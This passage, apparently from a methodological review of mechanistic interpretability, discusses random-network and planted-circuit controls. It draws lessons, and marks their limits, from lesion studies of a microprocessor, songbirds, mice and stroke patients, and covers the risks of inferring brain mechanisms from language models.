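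Some such findings are true. The word "awful" enters a random network as the same vector every time, and random layers don't erase all trace of it. A probe can therefore learn that reviews with this vector are usually negative, and an SAE can learn a latent that fires on the word, possibly with excellent precision and recall. But it would be wrong to claim that training produced the signal or that the network uses it to classify reviews.

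The same applies to circuits. A random network still computes some output from its input, and a search may correctly identify the parts responsible. But for a task like IOI, the network has no behaviour worth explaining, and a normalised score can hide this. If the average logit difference is 0.02 for the full network, 0 for the fully ablated network and 0.02 for the circuit, faithfulness is a perfect 1. Researchers should therefore report the random network's raw logit differences too.

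Partly randomised networks help show where a signal comes from. In one experiment, researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When the researchers kept these embeddings but randomised all later weights, the last layer still explained 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end the difference from the random layers was highly significant. Most of the signal was nevertheless already in the embeddings, which are themselves learned in training.

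Random controls can't solve every problem the paper raises. Correcting for the number of tests removed the salmon's false result, but neither that correction nor a random network would help choose between two circuits that explain a trained model equally well. If A and B are the two inputs to an OR gate, for example, the paper shows that forcing A on when both would normally be off separates the candidates, because it changes the network's output but not the output of the circuit with only B.

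### How far planted circuits resemble natural ones

The positive controls' main weakness is that they leave out much of what makes circuits hard to find. Tracr gives each variable its own directions, so no two signals overlap. InterpBench penalises any effect from components outside the intended circuit, which discourages backups among them. Its 16 main cases have at most 8 edges each, while ACDC's circuit for IOI has 402. Methods that test one edge at a time easily miss the inputs to an OR gate, so redundancy would probably cause more omissions than the InterpBench results suggest.

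Success on a planted circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a language model. Failure is more informative, since an artificial circuit should be easier, but it isn't conclusive. For example, exact patching did badly on the one known IOI circuit but very well on GPT-2 small. A failure may also be partly due to how the true circuit was defined, as it was for the "x" model that Miller and colleagues re-examined.

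Researchers can make the controls harder by adding the difficulties they lack. They could give a compiled model a second head that computes the same average, with a later step that needs only one of the two, and check whether the completeness test detects when a claim omits either head. They could also compile two programs into one network so that some heads serve both, and check whether the tests assign those heads correctly. If a test works on single heads but fails on duplicated ones, researchers would know not to trust its results on a model with backups.

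## Where comparisons with electronic circuits and brains fail

Interpretability researchers took the word "circuit" from electronics and ablation from brain science, where scientists damage part of an animal's brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Both comparisons have helped interpretability researchers design tests, but they can also lead to conclusions that the tests don't support.

### What the word "circuit" suggests

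An electronic circuit has separate parts, fixed wiring and a known job for each part. In an adder, the signal from one gate reaches only the gates the designer connected to that gate, whatever numbers are being added.

Trained networks differ from electronic circuits in three ways. Every head in a transformer writes to a residual stream that all later components can read, so an edge in a claimed circuit represents a measured effect rather than a wire. The weights stay fixed after training, but the tokens that a head reads depend on the prompt, so information takes different routes for different prompts. A head can also do more than one job, like the induction heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

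The comparison would be risky even if neural networks were more like electronic circuits. Breaking a part of an electronic circuit often doesn't reveal what that part does, although the parts are separate and the wiring is fixed.

### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from brain science to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. They could compare each result with how the chip actually works, because engineers understand it at every level, from its 3,510 transistors up to the registers that hold numbers and the unit that does arithmetic. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

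Each lesion forced one transistor into the "on" state to test whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors belong to simple devices, such as adders, that any program can use. One game presumably needs a certain device before its first frame and the others don't. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude from these results that it contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. The measurements are correct, and because the processor is deterministic, they are not chance findings like those in the dead salmon's brain.

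The number of transistors that seem specific to one game also depends on how many games are tested. If Jonas and Kording had tested only Donkey Kong, every transistor that stopped the game when disabled would have seemed specific to it, including the 1,560 that all three games need. Similarly, an attention head can seem specific to one task because the researcher tested too few other tasks.

The lesions also had a reference value, although Jonas and Kording don't call it that. They forced transistors into the "on" state, which fixes their output, and described this as removing them. If a transistor is normally on while a game starts, forcing it on changes nothing, but forcing it off might stop the game. Some of the 1,565 harmless lesions may therefore have been harmless only because the transistors were forced on rather than off.

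Other methods produced both false positives and false negatives. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting that brightness. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. The test correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But it indicated a link between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

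Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip could repeat a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this, because activation patching compares two prompts that differ in a single fact. The chip results are therefore a stronger warning about plain ablation than about patching. In other ways the chip was easier to analyze, since a small team designed it with separate modules, which training may not produce.

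### What a lesion can locate

Lesion studies infer that an ability depends in some way on a brain region if damage to that region impairs the ability. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, explain how researchers strengthen this inference with dissociations. In a dissociation, a lesion impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, a lesion elsewhere does the reverse.

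Suppose a patient with damage to region X can repeat words but can't name objects. Naming might be harder, so damage anywhere would affect it first. But suppose a second patient, with damage to region Y, can name objects but can't repeat words. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, so the two abilities must depend on at least partly different things.

A double dissociation, in which removing one part disrupts only one task and removing another disrupts only a second task, doesn't reveal what either part does. Removing one transistor can stop only Donkey Kong and removing another can stop only Space Invaders, although neither transistor has a function specific to one game. Similarly, if a language model needs one head only for task A and another only for task B, that pattern is just as compatible with two general-purpose heads.

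Natural lesions have further problems. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so the damage almost never matches the borders of a functional area and rarely affects only the area of interest. Doctors usually see patients days, weeks or years after the injury, when the brain may have reorganised. Some surgical lesions also cut nerve fibres that merely pass through the area, which disconnects regions the surgeon never touched.

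Different kinds of lesion can give opposite results. Bell and Bultitude cite studies of the frontal eye fields, an area that helps control eye movements. Permanent damage there weakened the inhibition of eye movements, but temporary inactivation by magnetic stimulation strengthened it.

### Silencing an area and destroying it

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared suddenly silencing brain areas with permanently damaging them. In zebra finches, a small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. When the researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, five birds produced degraded song that resembled the babbling of young birds. When the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds were silent at first, but two days later they sang much as they had before the operation.

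The lesions show that an adult bird can sing without Nif, although the silencing experiment alone would suggest that Nif is part of the mechanism that produces the song.

To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. They analysed the 4 of 11 birds that had lost more than 80% of Nif on that side. Activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were severely degraded, but by the second day the birds reliably sang as before.

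The likely explanation is that HVC can't work properly when its input from Nif suddenly disappears, but recovers as its neurons adjust their own excitability. A simulation with this kind of adjustment predicted that songs would at first slow down and break off early, and both happened. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could have the same effect.

Relearning is a less likely explanation, because the birds that lost Nif on both sides hadn't sung at all before their normal song returned. The birds with damage on one side did sing while they recovered, so they can't show whether relearning was involved. Rats showed a similar pattern. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely disrupted a learned sequence of two lever presses, although rats in an earlier study had performed it normally 5 to 10 days after losing that area. One rat that underwent both procedures showed the same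 contrast.

Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but no information from it, and instructive if it contributes information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. Their results suggest that Nif is permissive for adult song, though they think it is instructive when young birds learn to sing.

Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, comments in Reardon's news report *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015) that any one manipulation may reveal only part of the picture. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that lesions are right and silencing is wrong.

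Behavior can also recover despite a lasting change in neural activity. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then came to closely resemble the original again. But some HVC activity remained abnormal. For example, single neurons fired at a lower rate while the birds were at rest. A normal song is therefore weak evidence that the original mechanism has returned.

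### Silencing one hemisphere or both

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that had to remember which movement to make after a delay. During the delay, activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicts the coming movement. Li and colleagues silenced much of this area in one hemisphere and found that the activity was highly robust.

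This could be because each hemisphere maintains the plan by itself, because the two hold redundant copies, or because each depends on the other. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the experiment to show how different interventions can decide between such explanations. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had still not recovered by the end of the delay. These results suggest that either hemisphere can hold the plan, and that an intact one can restore it in the other.

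This resembles the OR gates in language models, except that the silenced hemisphere recovered after the silencing ended. A head computes its output only once at each token position, so it can't recover there. The closest test in a transformer would be to ablate a group of heads at a few positions, let them run normally at later ones, and check whether their output returns to normal. The researcher would then repeat the test with the suspected partners also ablated at the same positions. The test needs random groups of the same total size for comparison.

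### How ablations differ from lesions

The largest difference is that a brain keeps adapting after damage. It can change its excitability within hours and relearn a skill over days or weeks. A frozen network compensates only within a single run, and a second run on the same prompt gives the same result. Ablating a frozen network is therefore more like silencing Nif than destroying it, because in both cases the rest of the system has no time to adapt. A researcher can train the ablated model further to see whether it recovers, but that changes the model under study.

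Networks are also much easier to measure. A researcher can undo an ablation exactly and run the same prompt with and without it, while recording every activation. Otchy and colleagues had to rely on recordings from four birds after the lesion, and they couldn't restore Nif in any of them. With a network, sampling error comes mainly from the choice of prompts and random controls, and a researcher can easily add more of both.

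Network researchers also have the advantage of choosing the reference value. Activation patching can replace a component's activation with its value on a different input, whereas muscimol suppresses an area's activity but can't replace it with the pattern from a different song. The earlier test for general-purpose components therefore also distinguishes permissive parts, which only provide support, from instructive ones.

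Finally, a brain lesion damages whatever tissue is in its area, whereas researchers choose which units to ablate. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, zeroed 30% of the weights in one kind of attention layer, one block at a time, and repeated this with 100 random selections, which is more selective than any stroke. Ablating a head also doesn't cut off signals on their way to other components, because the residual stream bypasses the head. But a precise ablation can still target the wrong unit. If a head has two functions, ablating it removes both, just as a stroke can damage two neighbouring areas.

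### Errors that survive the differences

Exact repetition removes measurement noise, and full access shows what else changed. Neither fixes a conclusion that doesn't follow from the result, and the same mistakes are possible in chips, animals and networks:

| Mistaken conclusion | In a chip or an animal | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stops without this part, so the part is specific to it | Transistors that stop only one game | An induction head tested against tasks without repeated text |
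| The behaviour survives without this part, so the part does nothing | One of two hemispheres | One of two inputs to an OR gate |
| The behaviour stops without this part, so the part supplied the information | Nif in adult birds | A head that supplies later layers with a constant |
| A signal tracks a property, so the system uses it | Transistors tuned to brightness | A latent with high precision and recall but no effect on the output |
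| The output is normal, so the mechanism is the usual one | Recovered song with abnormal activity in HVC | A patch that works through a normally unused pathway |

Hu and colleagues make the best case that lessons from neuroscience transfer despite the differences. They don't claim that networks work like brains. Their argument is that both fields have to infer mechanisms from similar kinds of evidence, and that neuroscience has had longer to learn which inferences fail. Neuroscientists once hoped that single selective neurons, such as those that respond to faces, would explain recognition. They later had to ask what whole populations encode, how that information changes over time and which other areas use it. Hu and colleagues turn this history into six principles, numbered from 0 to 5:

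0. Every conclusion depends on how the researcher made the measurement.
1. The choice of what to study (a neuron, a feature, a circuit or the activity of a whole population) is itself a hypothesis.
2. Information can be present without the system using it.
3. Showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does.
4. Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts depend on one another.
5. An explanation should be tested under other conditions, such as different random seeds, to find out what stays the same.

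The last principle can change the first choice. For example, if individual SAE latents differ between training runs but together cover the same space, the stable object is the space rather than any one latent. The principles help readers spot overstated claims, but deciding whether an effect is large enough still requires controls and thresholds like those in the earlier tests.

Under their third principle, Hu and colleagues draw a misleading parallel between the songbird results and self-repair in language models. Both show that an intervention affects more than its target, but the errors are in opposite directions. Silencing Nif disrupted HVC, which made Nif look more important for song than it is, whereas self-repair makes a head look less important than it is. Spoofing is a closer parallel to Nif because it also disrupts later parts that could otherwise have functioned. Researchers who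 expect only self-repair will assume that ablation always underestimates a component's importance, and may include parts that don't belong in the circuit.

### Stroke patients as an external standard

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, propose a much more direct transfer. Their February 2026 preprint argues that interpretability lacks a standard from outside the model, and that stroke research can supply one, because it has recorded for more than a century which brain damage causes which language errors. Their method has four steps:

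1. They sorted the errors of stroke patients into types, such as semantic errors ("goat" for "sheep") and phonemic errors ("sheeb"). The abstract gives 410 patients, but the analysis used 214 for naming pictures and 184 for completing sentences.
2. For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the amount of damage from a patient's mix of errors. On patients left out of the fitting, the best regression explained 26% of the variance for naming and 21% for sentences.
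3. They added random noise to some of the weights in one layer at a time of a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, and gave the damaged model the same tests.
4. They entered the model's errors into the regressions to get a predicted brain lesion. They then found the five patients with the most similar errors and compared the prediction with those patients' average lesion.

The prediction matched these five patients better than it matched random groups of five in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence conditions, compared with an expected 50%. The average gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

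One merit of this approach is that clinicians designed the tests for patients, so nobody chose them to make a model look good. Another is that the types of error are more informative than a total score. Phonemic errors were much rarer in the damaged models than in patients, probably because language models work with words and pieces of words rather than sounds.

But the match is weak evidence about the language model, because both sides of the comparison start from the same mix of errors. Suppose patients with mostly semantic errors tend to have damage in region V, and someone makes up a mix with 80% semantic errors without running any model. The regression predicts damage in V, and the five patients with the most similar errors have damage there, so the two match. Fridriksson and colleagues write that the method doesn't guarantee a match. One could test this by putting invented mixes of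 errors through the same steps and counting how often they beat random groups. If they also do so about two thirds of the time, the language model's result adds no evidence beyond what invented errors provide.

The tiny p-values also overstate the evidence, because they were calculated as if the conditions were independent, even though many differ only in how much noise the same layer received. In another result, models with mostly semantic errors led to predicted damage along one brain pathway, and those with mostly phonemic errors along another. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this split may come from the patients' data rather than the model, which is also a weakness of the main result. Two of the authors also have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

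Even a convincing match could not check a claimed circuit, because noise spread across a layer doesn't test any particular head or connection. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest a better experiment, in which researchers start from each patient's errors and look for the layers where damage reproduces them. If damage to one set of layers consistently reproduced patients' semantic errors, and damage to another set consistently reproduced their phonological errors, this would be evidence about how the model is organised. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with single heads, using random heads from the same layers as controls.

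### From a network to a claim about the brain

A claim in the other direction, that the brain uses a mechanism because a network does, needs evidence from brains. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the outside world, since the model may compute the same answers differently. Inferring a brain mechanism from a network is especially risky with language models, because they learn from text that people wrote and so will often make the same choices as people, whether or not they do so in the same way.

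Simulating an animal's actual wiring doesn't establish which neurons the animal needs. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) tested a simulated circuit of 148 fly neurons that earlier researchers had extracted from a map of the fly's neural connections. The circuit produced the walking rhythm in all 32 simulations reserved for testing, and removing any one of its three interneurons made it fail. It looked like the only circuit of its size, but when Mahdavi and colleagues doubled the permitted loss in performance from 0.05 to 0.10, they found alternatives with 148 or 149 neurons. Changing the task also changed which neurons the simulation needed. Mahdavi and colleagues present these as results about the simulator, and they explicitly don't claim that a fly needs these neurons or can do without the others.

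Suppose someone proposes that people solve IOI sentences as GPT-2 small is claimed to, by tracking the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. People do choose "Mary", but they would also do so if they simply suppressed the name "John", so independent evidence has to come from a prediction on which the two accounts disagree. If people track the position, brain recordings should contain a signal that is similar for different names repeated in the same place but changes when the place changes. If they suppress the name, the signal should follow the name wherever it occurs.

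The recordings must be new, and the researchers should decide on the analysis before collecting them. They should also compare the network with untrained networks and with networks that do the task equally well by a different method. If all the networks predict the recordings equally well, the recordings don't favour the proposed mechanism.

Finding the signal would still not show that the brain uses it. The researchers would also need to disrupt it and check for the errors the proposal predicts, such as people confusing the giver with the receiver while still remembering the two names they read. Because a sudden disturbance can impair other areas, as it did in the songbirds, the test should include a disturbance of similar strength elsewhere. Evidence from patients with lasting damage to the same area would also help, provided someone had tested them both soon after the injury and later.
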